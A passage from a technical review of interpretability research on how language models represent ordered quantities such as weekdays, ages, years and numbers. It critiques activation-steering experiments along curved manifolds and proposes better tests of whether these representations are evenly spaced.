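Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) report the fullest experiment of this kind in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B small addition problems, such as which day is four days after Monday, or how old Bob is if he is five years older than Alice. They saved the layer 28 activation at the last token of each prompt, grouped the activations by correct answer, and fitted a spline through the group averages in a space of 64 principal components.

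They then fitted a second curve to the outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for everything else. They measured the difference between two lists p and q by the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. In the weekday task, the model puts most of its probability on one day and much of the rest on the neighbouring days, so the output curve forms a loop like the activation curve.

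Across many pairs of points, they correlated the length of the path along the output curve with both the length of the path along the activation curve and the straight-line distance between the activations. The first two columns of figures in the table give these correlations.

| Task | Path length against output path | Straight distance against output path | Distance from natural outputs, curved steering | Distance from natural outputs, straight steering | R² of reverse search | R² of straight line |
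|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The middle columns come from steering. For up to 50 pairs of values in each task, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one value's average to the other's through 50 points and averaged the output probabilities over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability passed through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that were not neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer. Each score is the sum, over the 50 points, of the distance between the output and the nearest point on the output curve. Steering along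 the straight line scored about 2.8 times as high on average as steering along the curve.

The last two columns come from the reverse test, in which the researchers chose 20 points along the output curve and searched for a path of activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line and could change only the first 32 principal components. The resulting path bent towards the activation curve in every task, though much less for ages than for the others. This is the study's best evidence that the later layers respond to the shape of the curve, because the search was set up only to match the outputs.

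### Why matching curves do not establish intervals

All of these results compare arc length with a distance between output distributions, not with a difference in age, and that distance depends on how certain the model is. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by δ, the Hellinger distance between them is √(1 − e^(−δ²/8σ²)). For small differences, this is about δ/(2.8σ), so the length of the output curve measures differences in age relative to the model's uncertainty.

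If the uncertainty is the same at every age, equal output lengths stand for equal numbers of years. But if the standard deviation is always a tenth of the age, the stretch of output curve from 20 to 40 has a length of about 2.5, and so does the stretch from 40 to 80. An activation curve that matched this output curve perfectly would be logarithmic in age. Fechner's scale of sensation, built from just noticeable differences, has the same difficulty.

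Path lengths accumulate, which also raises the correlations. The distance from age 20 to age 60 includes the distance from 20 to 40, in both the activations and the outputs. The ages run from 10 to 100, which gives 90 gaps between neighbours. If those gaps were all equal in the outputs but varied at random between 0.5 and 1.5 in the activations, the two sets of gaps would be unrelated, but the path lengths between all pairs of ages would still typically correlate above 0.99.

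Wurgaft and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. They added points between some of the averages and left out pairs of points on the same stretch, which would inflate the correlation. But on an open curve such as the one for ages, every path is part of the same line, so leaving out some pairs can't remove the effect. Straight-line distances don't accumulate in this way, which explains some of the difference between the correlations of 0.999 and 0.36. On a loop, no path is longer than half the loop, so uneven gaps affect the correlation more. The correlation of 0.89 for months may therefore be more informative than the 0.999 for ages. A better test would correlate only the gaps between neighbours, then compare those gaps with the variable itself.

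The sweeps do not test spacing either. For letters and ages, the coordinate u was the value's place in the list, and the sweeps took equal steps in u. A sweep of 50 points from age 36 to age 85 moves one year at a time, so each point is the average activation for one age. Steady progress through the ages shows that the model gives the right age when it receives the average activation for that age, however far apart the averages are. For weekdays and months, u was the angle around the loop in the first two principal components, and equal steps in angle need not cover equal distances along the loop.

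The scores also don't measure spacing. Each output is scored only by its distance from the nearest point on the output curve, so a sweep that stayed on Monday for 49 points and then moved to Thursday would score close to zero. The R² in the reverse test also uses the nearest point, so it measures whether two paths have the same shape, not how fast one moves along them.

The comparison between straight and curved steering also has a confound. The straight sweeps replaced the whole activation, while the curved sweeps replaced only its 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation. Losing the rest may account for some of the worse outputs under straight steering. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 components would separate this effect from the effect of the path's shape. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, where the last token's activation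 largely determines the answer, so a match between activations and outputs is less surprising than it would be in the middle of the network.

The study also includes a task with a continuous variable, the position of a car in a simulated valley. A separate network learned to predict the next image of the car. Path lengths in its activations correlated at 0.99 with path lengths in its "outputs", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But these outputs are probabilities for each position, which the researchers calculated from the distances between an activation and the average activation for each position. The two sets of path lengths would therefore very likely correlate however the network encoded position.

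### Distances defined by the outputs

Instead of measuring ordinary distance, one can define the length of a step by how much it changes the output. Let δ be a small change to an activation and p the output distribution before the change. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives the approximation

KL(p‖p_δ) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new distribution p_δ differs from p. The matrix J describes how the final activation responds to small changes at the edited layer, and H describes how the output probabilities respond to the final activation. The step's length is √(δᵀGδ). Mathematicians call G a pullback metric because it carries a measure of distance on the outputs back to the activations. *FishBack* (2026) points out that H is enough for edits to the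 final activation, but edits at earlier layers also require J.

With this definition, small steps of equal length change the output equally, however the model encodes the quantity. This would also hold for a model that represented ages logarithmically, so equal output steps along such a path are not evidence of interval structure. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, note that the two sets of distances match by definition.

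The earlier example of ten decade digits shows how far the two kinds of length can differ. Each steering step added 0.25 times a digit's value to its logit. The pullback length of a small step like this is the dose, here 0.25, multiplied by the standard deviation of the output digits. The variance fell from 8.25 before steering to 0.9 after four steps, so the length of the same dose fell from about 0.72 to 0.24. To keep the pullback length equal, the dose after four steps would have to be about three times the initial dose. Steps of equal pullback length would help keep the visible effect steady, but they would not show how the model spaces the decades.

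Calculating J for every step takes a lot of computation. Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network to place activations so that the distances between them matched Hellinger distances between outputs, then steered along the paths this network implied. They used the same four tasks as Wurgaft and colleagues. At the end of the path, the target answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as under straight or spline steering, whichever did better. The outputs along the way were closer to natural ones for weekdays and months, but further from them for letters and ages. The spline through the averages is therefore not the best path by every measure. Oozeer and colleagues do not claim that a true smooth curve exists, because each task has only a few hundred facts, each in about 21 phrasings.

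### Steering the mean of a number distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a setting where the quantity is a number and the model's uncertainty can be observed. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the average activations followed a strongly curved path.

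Steering in a straight line from the average activation for 300 towards the average for 700 raised both the mean and the variance of the output. By the time the mean reached 500, the output distribution was much wider than intended. Steering along a spline through the averages kept the standard deviation close to 100.

The output at a point halfway between two averages can be wide or narrow, depending on how the model processes activations there. Averaging the two sets of probabilities would give a distribution with two humps and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or 224. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities of two exact normal distributions would give a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100. The widening in this model may therefore not occur in others, so each new model needs its own check.

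The widening matters for an equal-step test because the expected value moves faster where the output variance is larger. A straight sweep could therefore give a bent response curve even if the mean were evenly encoded. Steering that keeps the standard deviation constant removes this distortion. Every number from 0 to 999 is a single token in this model, so the experimenter can calculate the output mean directly from the probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues followed the averages in order of their known means, so their result shows that the curve preserves the shape of the distribution, but not that equal arc lengths raise the mean equally. Taking steps of equal arc length from 300, 400 and 500 would test this.

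Activations can also leave this curve without steering. When the numbers in the list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the output mean adjusted quickly, but the variance increased and took about 300 tokens to settle. Some activations away from the curve may therefore be normal when the context leaves the mean uncertain. To decide whether a steered activation is abnormal, the experimenter should compare it with unedited activations from such contexts, as well as measure its distance from the curve.

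Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell neighbouring means apart. A probe trained on means of 300 and 350 did progressively worse on pairs of higher means, which is further evidence that no single direction works across the whole range. They then steered along a path built from a family of such probes, each for a different mean. This kept the standard deviation steady only for means between about 300 and 500, so a path built from probes cannot fully replace one that follows the activations.

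### Ages and temperatures described in words

A curved path can be built from straight segments, as Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) did in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They saved activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences giving a person's age or the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. They divided each range into 5 to 10 bins of equal width, averaged the activations in each bin, joined neighbouring averages with straight segments, and placed 5 to 10 evenly spaced points between each pair. Starting from a sentence near the middle of the range, they steered to each point and recorded the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" for temperature, or "young" and "elderly" for age.

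The word probabilities changed smoothly along the path, which suggests that the model uses the information at a layer well before the one Wurgaft and colleagues chose. But the bins have equal widths in years or degrees, and every pair of neighbouring bins gets the same number of points, however far apart their averages are, so equal steps along this path are again equal steps in the label. The words also form at best an ordinal scale, and the probability of a middle word such as "nice" should rise and then fall with any encoding that preserves the order.

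An experimenter could still use the same outputs to test spacing. For each pair of neighbouring words, such as "warm" and "hot", they would find the temperature at which the second word becomes more likely than the first in unedited sentences, and the arc length at which this happens in steered sentences. Seven words give six such crossings, and the experimenter would then plot temperature against arc length for each one. If the points lie on a straight line, equal arc lengths stand for equal differences in temperature over that range. The words don't have to be evenly spaced, because they serve only to match steered activations with unedited ones.

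### When path length measures the variable

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, prove that arc length is proportional to distance in the variable under two conditions. They scale the part of the activation that represents the variable to length 1, and write φ(z) for the resulting vector when the value is z. The distance d(z, z′) between two values might be the number of years between them. The conditions are:

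- Each value has its own φ(z), which changes continuously with the value.
- For values that are close together, the cosine between φ(z) and φ(z′) is q(d²), where q is a smooth function that falls as d² increases from zero. The same q applies everywhere along the range.

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. The cosine is 1 when d is 0, so for a short step

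‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2(q(0) − q(d²)) ≈ −2q′(0)d².

A short step of size d in the variable therefore has length √(−2q′(0)) · d in activation space. Cutting a longer path into ever shorter steps and adding them up gives

arc length = √(−2q′(0)) × distance in the variable.

On the semicircle of years, for instance, the constant is 0.031 per year.

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the second condition, which requires that a short step of a given size produce the same change in activation wherever it starts. This is already interval structure on a small scale. The theorem extends it to long steps and shows that the curve may bend in any way. It gives no reason to expect the condition to hold for a particular variable, so an experimenter has to test that.

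Modell and colleagues tested this condition on the years 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions, to isolate the part of the activation that represents years. They estimated arc length by linking each activation to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. The years fell in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the condition failed for plain differences in years because recent years were further apart along the curve than earlier ones.

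They then replaced the year with log(2019 − year), because GPT-2 was released in 2019, and found a correlation of 0.99 between arc length and distance in this new variable. This is the same reference-year code, measured along a curve instead of a straight line. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

The correlation of 0.99 is weaker support than it looks, because arc lengths that followed the logarithmic scale exactly would still correlate with plain differences in years at about 0.93. Modell and colleagues also chose the new scale after seeing the first one fail, and did not compare it with other scales that stretch recent years. They acknowledge that, in their method of measuring arc length, a single link between two distant parts of the curve creates a short cut and can cause enormous errors, so they often had to remove such links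 by hand. Fitting a spline through averages avoids this problem when the values are known.

A more direct test would measure each decade's arc length separately, on activations that weren't used to choose the scale. If the years are evenly spaced, the ten lengths should be equal. If the spacing instead follows the logarithm of the distance from 2019, the lengths should grow slowly at first and then quickly, with the 1980s about 1.9 times as long as the 1950s. Because these lengths don't accumulate from one decade to the next, a wrong scale would be easier to detect.

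## Testing the positions between known values

A curve drawn through the average activations for the seven days also crosses the gaps between them, where only the fitting formula determines its path. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might stand for midnight, for doubt about which day it is, or for nothing. To find out, an experimenter can move across the gap in small steps, measure how strongly the model reacts to a small push at each point, and look for ordinary inputs whose activations fall there. Gupta and colleagues did all three, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the weekday curve is really seven separate states arranged in a circle.

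### A staircase at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues fitted the curve the same way as Wurgaft and colleagues, whose steering had moved smoothly from day to day, but used a much earlier layer and different prompts. They put each day into 20 plain sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the layer 2 activation at the day's name around the curve in equal steps, and recorded the output probabilities and the layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence.

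The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so one trip around the circle produced seven flat regions. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it did not arise only at the final output. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response.

A staircase can also appear because the output vocabulary has no word for a day between Monday and Tuesday. If the log-odds of "Tuesday" against "Monday" rose in a straight line from −10 to 10 across the gap, the probability of "Tuesday" would still jump from 0.007 a quarter of the way across to 0.993 at three quarters. Plotting the log-odds distinguishes this case from a true flat region, which is flat in the log-odds too.

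Gupta and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing sentences after which the model rarely names a day. The seven day names had 2.1 per cent of the probability after these sentences, compared with 73.9 per cent in the answers to the weekday arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used. Gupta and colleagues also removed the day names from the output. The changes became much smaller but the seven peaks remained, so the day names account for much of the staircase but not all of it.

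### Measuring sensitivity

The Jacobian J of the map from the steered activation to a later one determines how much the later activation changes after a small push. The pullback metric uses the same kind of matrix. For a direction v of length 1, the length of Jv is the sensitivity to a push along v. The Frobenius norm of J, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, combines the sensitivities in all directions.

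Gupta and colleagues computed J at 56 angles around the circle and 17 distances from its centre. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the push | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the space of the seven averages | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
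| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama, the regions of low sensitivity also stretch inward and outward from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

The first row shows the staircase again, measured another way. The other rows test a further claim, that points between the days lie outside the region the model normally handles. Earlier work had found that real activations tend to lie where sensitivity is low. Random pushes are the best test of the claim because they are not aimed at changing the day. Their effect is small, at 9 per cent in Llama, 25 per cent in Mistral and zero in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of flat regions is unclear, and that low sensitivity may not reliably identify normal activations.

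### Flat regions elsewhere, and the choice of layer

Flat regions also occur with prompts that aren't about weekdays. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts and replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with mixtures of the two prompts' activations, moving from one to the other in 50 steps. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the final activation hardly changed at first, jumped, and then hardly changed again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost steadily. They interpret the jump as a border between two stable regions and the steady change as movement within one.

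Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training. Untrained models had nearly straight curves, so training creates the flat regions. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

A staircase at an early layer is weak evidence about any particular concept, since two unrelated prompts can produce one. It may only show that the later layers move unusual activations back towards typical ones.

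Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced how these flat regions arise in GPT-2 Large. The regions became flatter as more layers separated the edit from the measurement. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Holding the feed-forward outputs constant removed the flat regions completely, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same curves, so this flattening is different from the levelling-off that layer normalisation can cause at large doses.

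The choice of layer can decide the result. A smooth response at layer 28 of 32 is weak evidence that the positions between days mean anything, because few layers remain to flatten it. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this on the arithmetic questions, where steering at the day's name at layer 2 gave steps and steering at the answer token at layer 28 gave a smooth curve. The comparison changes the token as well as the layer, but no single token works at every layer. Steering at the day's name gave the right answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14 but had stopped working entirely by layer 22, while steering at the answer token never worked before layer 18.

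It is best to sweep at several layers where steering works, measure at the same later point each time, and report every curve. A smooth response from an early layer is good evidence that positions between the known values are meaningful, because many later layers could have flattened the response but did not.

Steps from an early layer need a control. Birth years allow one that weekdays do not, because some real values can be left out when fitting the curve. The experimenter can fit the curve to the average activations for 1900, 1910, 1920 and so on, and then sweep from 1900 to 1910. The positions in between have meaning if the model gives the years between in order and the activations of people born in 1905 lie near the point where it answers 1905. If the answer jumps from 1900 to 1910, the experimenter can check whether the activations of people born in 1905 lie off the fitted curve. If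 they do, the curve is wrong, and the jump is not evidence about how the model represents the years between.

### Looking for inputs that land between the days

The gaps between weekdays would most naturally represent time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's activation towards the previous day, and later times shift it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts with clock times, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation with clock time (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

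They then tested whether the small shifts affect the model's predictions. They used 84 prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated the average hour from the model's probabilities. If positions around the circle stood for time, moving halfway to the next day should change the average by about twelve hours. The move changed it by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same length along a direction off the circle moved the average 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This direction was built from the difference between late and early times, so it was bound to be more likely to change the hour, but the result shows that the measure would have detected an effect from a push this small.

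The gaps might instead represent uncertainty about which of two days is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the two days and how strongly the sentence favoured one of them. They recorded the layer 28 activation at the final full stop. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved inward along one day's spoke instead of around the circle. When the days were two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

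The activations for an evenly balanced sentence formed two clusters, one near each day. Their average would lie between the clusters, where there were few activations, so an experimenter who plotted only averages would have found a false intermediate state. But for neighbouring days the clusters overlapped too much to separate, so the evidence is weakest for the gaps that the curve crosses, such as the one between Monday and Tuesday.

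Finally, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of ordinary web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used about a third to find the plane of the circle and projected the rest onto it. The activations for a single day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, and many fell between the positions of the days. To see why, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and seven distinct clusters appeared. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together without rotating the circle.

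This rules out a common kind of context that rotates the circle, but the search was narrow because every activation came from a token that names one day, which makes seven clusters likely from the start. A fairer search for points between the days would use expressions such as "the night between Monday and Tuesday", with activations read at a later word.

Gupta and colleagues also point out that weekdays are an unusually favourable case for finding discrete states, because there are only seven of them. They leave continuous quantities such as colour to future work. They add that the high sensitivity between the days might be specific to the curve they fitted, and that the circular arrangement can be real even if the points between the days mean nothing.

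### Discrete states can be evenly spaced

Flat regions are evidence against meaningful positions between the days, but not against equal spacing among the days themselves. Suppes (2009), in *Measurement Theory and Engineering*, gives rulers and sets of laboratory weights as everyday examples of finite, equally spaced scales. A box with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 grams has no 2.5-gram weight, yet the gaps are equal. Seven separate states can likewise form an interval scale with nothing between them, as long as neighbours are equally far apart.

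In the plane of the weekday circle, equal spacing would put neighbouring days 51.4 degrees apart. The actual gaps are fairly close to that, ranging from 44 to 60 degrees, with the largest about a third larger than the smallest. This comparison uses only the positions of the seven averages, so the staircase does not affect it.

Flat regions make the equal-step test too easy to pass. Suppose the averages for 1900, 1910 and 1920 are at positions 0, 1.2 and 2, and the model gives whichever of the three years is nearest. A dose of 1 moves 1900 to position 1, where the model answers 1910, and moves 1910 to position 2.2, where it answers 1920. Both steps appear to add ten years, although the first gap is 1.5 times as large as the second.

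The smallest dose that changes the answer is more informative. This dose is 0.6 going up from 1900 and 0.6 going down from 1910, and the two add up to the gap of 1.2. For 1910 and 1920, the doses are 0.4 each and add up to 0.8. If position alone determines the answer, the two doses always add up to the gap, even when the border is not halfway. If the sum differs from the measured gap, something besides position affects the answer.

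When the states are discrete, half-step and midpoint checks also have to land on real values. Tuesday is halfway between Monday and Wednesday, so one can test that midpoint, but no day lies halfway between Monday and Tuesday. With whole years, this matters little for steps of ten years or more, because a flat region one year wide adds a rounding error of at most half a year.

### What a digit code predicts

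A jumpy response to steering can also mean that the model stores a number in several parts and the size direction moves only some of them. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a separate circle for each digit of a number, with the digit d at an angle of 36d degrees. Probes for these circles recovered every digit of a number about 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. A probe that treated the whole number as a position on one large circle succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

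A straight size direction puts some digits out of order in such a code. If we regress the digits 0 to 9 on their two coordinates on the circle, the fitted direction points exactly at 7, and the position of digit d along it is proportional to cos(36°(d − 7)). The regression has an R² of 0.63 even though only the digits from 2 to 7 are in order, while 8 and 9 fall back towards the middle and 0 and 1 lie above 2.

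Adding a growing multiple of this direction moves every digit towards 7. A 3 rises through 4, 5 and 6, a 9 falls through 8, and a 0 goes backwards through 9 and 8. In the hundreds place, adding the same multiple would therefore raise 300 and lower 900. Real probes fit numbers much better than an R² of 0.63, so activations must contain more than one plain circle per digit.

To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the activation half a turn around one digit's circle at layer 3. This should add 5 to the digit, or subtract 5 if the digit is above 4, so editing the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and came close in about half. Edits along a linear value direction, scaled to reach a chosen number, produced that number less than 1 per cent of the time. The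 circles clearly matter, but the rate of exact success is too low for them to be the model's whole code for the number. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold the number in other forms, or may have passed some of the information on before layer 3.

### What a code of sine waves predicts

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a code with a size direction and circles together. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, they model the activation for a number a from 0 to 99 as

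h(a) = av + Σ [cos(2πa/T) p_T + sin(2πa/T) q_T],

with one term in the sum for each period T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The vector v is the size direction, and each pair of vectors p_T and q_T spans a circle that completes one turn every T numbers. With one circle, the shape is a helix, like a spring.

Adding δv changes the linear part from a to a + δ and leaves every circle at a. Suppose we start from 42 and add 7v. The linear part is now right for 49, but the circle with period 10 still matches numbers ending in 2, and the period of 2 still matches even numbers. If we add 10v instead, the periods 2, 5 and 10 are all correct for 52 already, because 10 is a multiple of each. Only the circle with period 100 is off, by 36 degrees. As the dose grows, the answer should therefore tend to go from 42 to 52 to 62. (The jumps in Karl Popper's steered birth years, from 1902 to 1929 and 1957, don't have this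 pattern.)

The effect of a push along v should also depend on the task. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation of a number in GPT-J with fitted versions and measured how much each raised the logit of the right answer. For addition, the full activation raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, the circles without the linear part by 6.83, and a polynomial in a with as many terms as the helix by 3.09. For integer division by 5, the polynomial and the helix each raised it by 4.55. A spacing test that uses only addition could therefore show little effect from the size direction, even if the model relies more on size in other tasks.

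The helix also shows that equal spacing does not guarantee a sensible order of distances. If v and the circles are at right angles, the squared distance between two numbers that differ by k is

k²‖v‖² + Σ 4r_T² sin²(πk/T),

where r_T is the radius of the circle. This depends only on k, so every step from one number to the next has the same length. But with a radius of 1 for periods 2, 5 and 10, no circle of period 100, and a linear part that advances 0.1 per number, 0 is 2.4 away from 1 and only 1.0 away from 10.

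Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found these waves in six models by training probes made of sine waves on numbers in ordinary sentences. For numbers left out of training, the probes identified the exact value more than 90 per cent of the time at most layers, far more often than linear probes did. The researchers also corrected up to 30 per cent of wrong multiplications and 42 per cent of wrong divisions by mixing in an activation that the probe associated with the right answer, though they chose the best mixture for each layer.

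The same kind of probe also gives some evidence that weekdays are evenly spaced. When it was fitted to six days, it correctly identified the seventh in every case except Monday, which Štefánik and colleagues attribute to a blind spot at the value zero. The probe's waves take their values at equal intervals, so it should have failed if the days were very unevenly spaced. But it only had to pick the right day, so the gaps between days could still differ moderately.

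### Months that the model adds as numbers

A model may not compute with a circle found in its activations. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 (for August) to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does the addition around layer 18 at the last token, using waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle of months does not reliably appear at that token until layers 22 to 25.

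Copying the relevant part of the activation from a question about months into an ordinary addition made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60 per cent of cases, counting both kinds of answer. These waves can easily explain an answer exactly 100 too high, because 100 is a multiple of every period, so 14 and 114 match all the waves equally well. Such an answer would be strange on any single scale of size.

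To steer such a code to a number n, the experimenter has to turn every circle to the angle for n, which is 2πn/T on a circle with period T. Feucht and colleagues did this at layer 18 with probes trained only on addition, and the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours moved to the intended targets. However, they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which takes the activations far from their normal range. They suggest that changing the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

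### Values and controls that separate the codes

Digit and wave codes are hard to detect with round numbers. Of the 26 numbers that Cacioli used, 17 are 10 or larger, and all of those except 15 are multiples of ten. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 have the same values at every multiple of ten, so they add nothing to the distances between those 16 numbers. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the three smooth formulas fitted badly, with an R² below 0.20, and they never did. Because most of the numbers were round, this result is weak evidence about whether waves are present.

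Cacioli also compared how well the logarithm and the number of digits explain the distances. The logarithm accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variance, and the number of digits for 8 to 15 per cent. This is good evidence that the compression does not come only from the length of the numbers. But the comparison does not test for a code that stores each digit separately, because numbers such as 134 and 139 have the same number of digits.

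Consecutive whole numbers with the same number of digits, such as 110 to 159, are much better, preferably in a model that gives each a single token. Using numbers with the same number of digits also avoids the break that Kantamneni and Tegmark found at 100 in GPT-J's first principal component. The table gives the predictions for such numbers, assuming the digit circles are equally large and the waves are large compared with the linear part.

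| Code | Step from 134 to 135, and from 139 to 140 | Further from 140 | Answers as the dose grows from 142 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One smooth but uneven scale | Nearly equal | 150 | 143, 144, 145 and so on |
| Evenly spaced discrete states | Equal | 150 | The same, with a flat region at each |
| A circle for each digit | The second is 1.4 times as long | 145 | Digits turn towards fixed values, some of them downward |
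| A line and sine waves | Equal | 145 | 152, 162 and so on |

The step from 139 to 140 is longer in the digit code because it changes two digits.

The model's ordinary mistakes are also evidence, and they are easy to collect. When Levy and Geva had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. When they had it compare numbers that differ in only one digit, it was wrong in 6 per cent of cases for the units, 3 per cent for the tens and 8 per cent for the hundreds. If the model placed numbers on a single scale of size, even an uneven one, those that differ in the hundreds should be the easiest to tell apart.

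Fitted waves need controls too, because enough of them can fit almost anything. Kantamneni and Tegmark refitted the helix with the numbers in random order, and the refitted helix had no effect on the answers. Levy and Geva fitted digit circles in other bases, where accuracy was mostly below 20 per cent. Base 5 did better, as expected, because a number's last digit in base 10 determines its last digit in base 5.

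A peak in a plot of wave strength is not enough either, because numbers at different points in the wave may still be hard to separate. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that an LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer, the type used in current language models. Yet numbers with different last digits were far harder to separate in the LSTM, because other variation obscured the wave. The researchers therefore also trained a classifier to predict the remainder when a number is divided by the period. If the classifier fails on numbers left out of its training, the wave is a poor explanation for jumps in a steering experiment.
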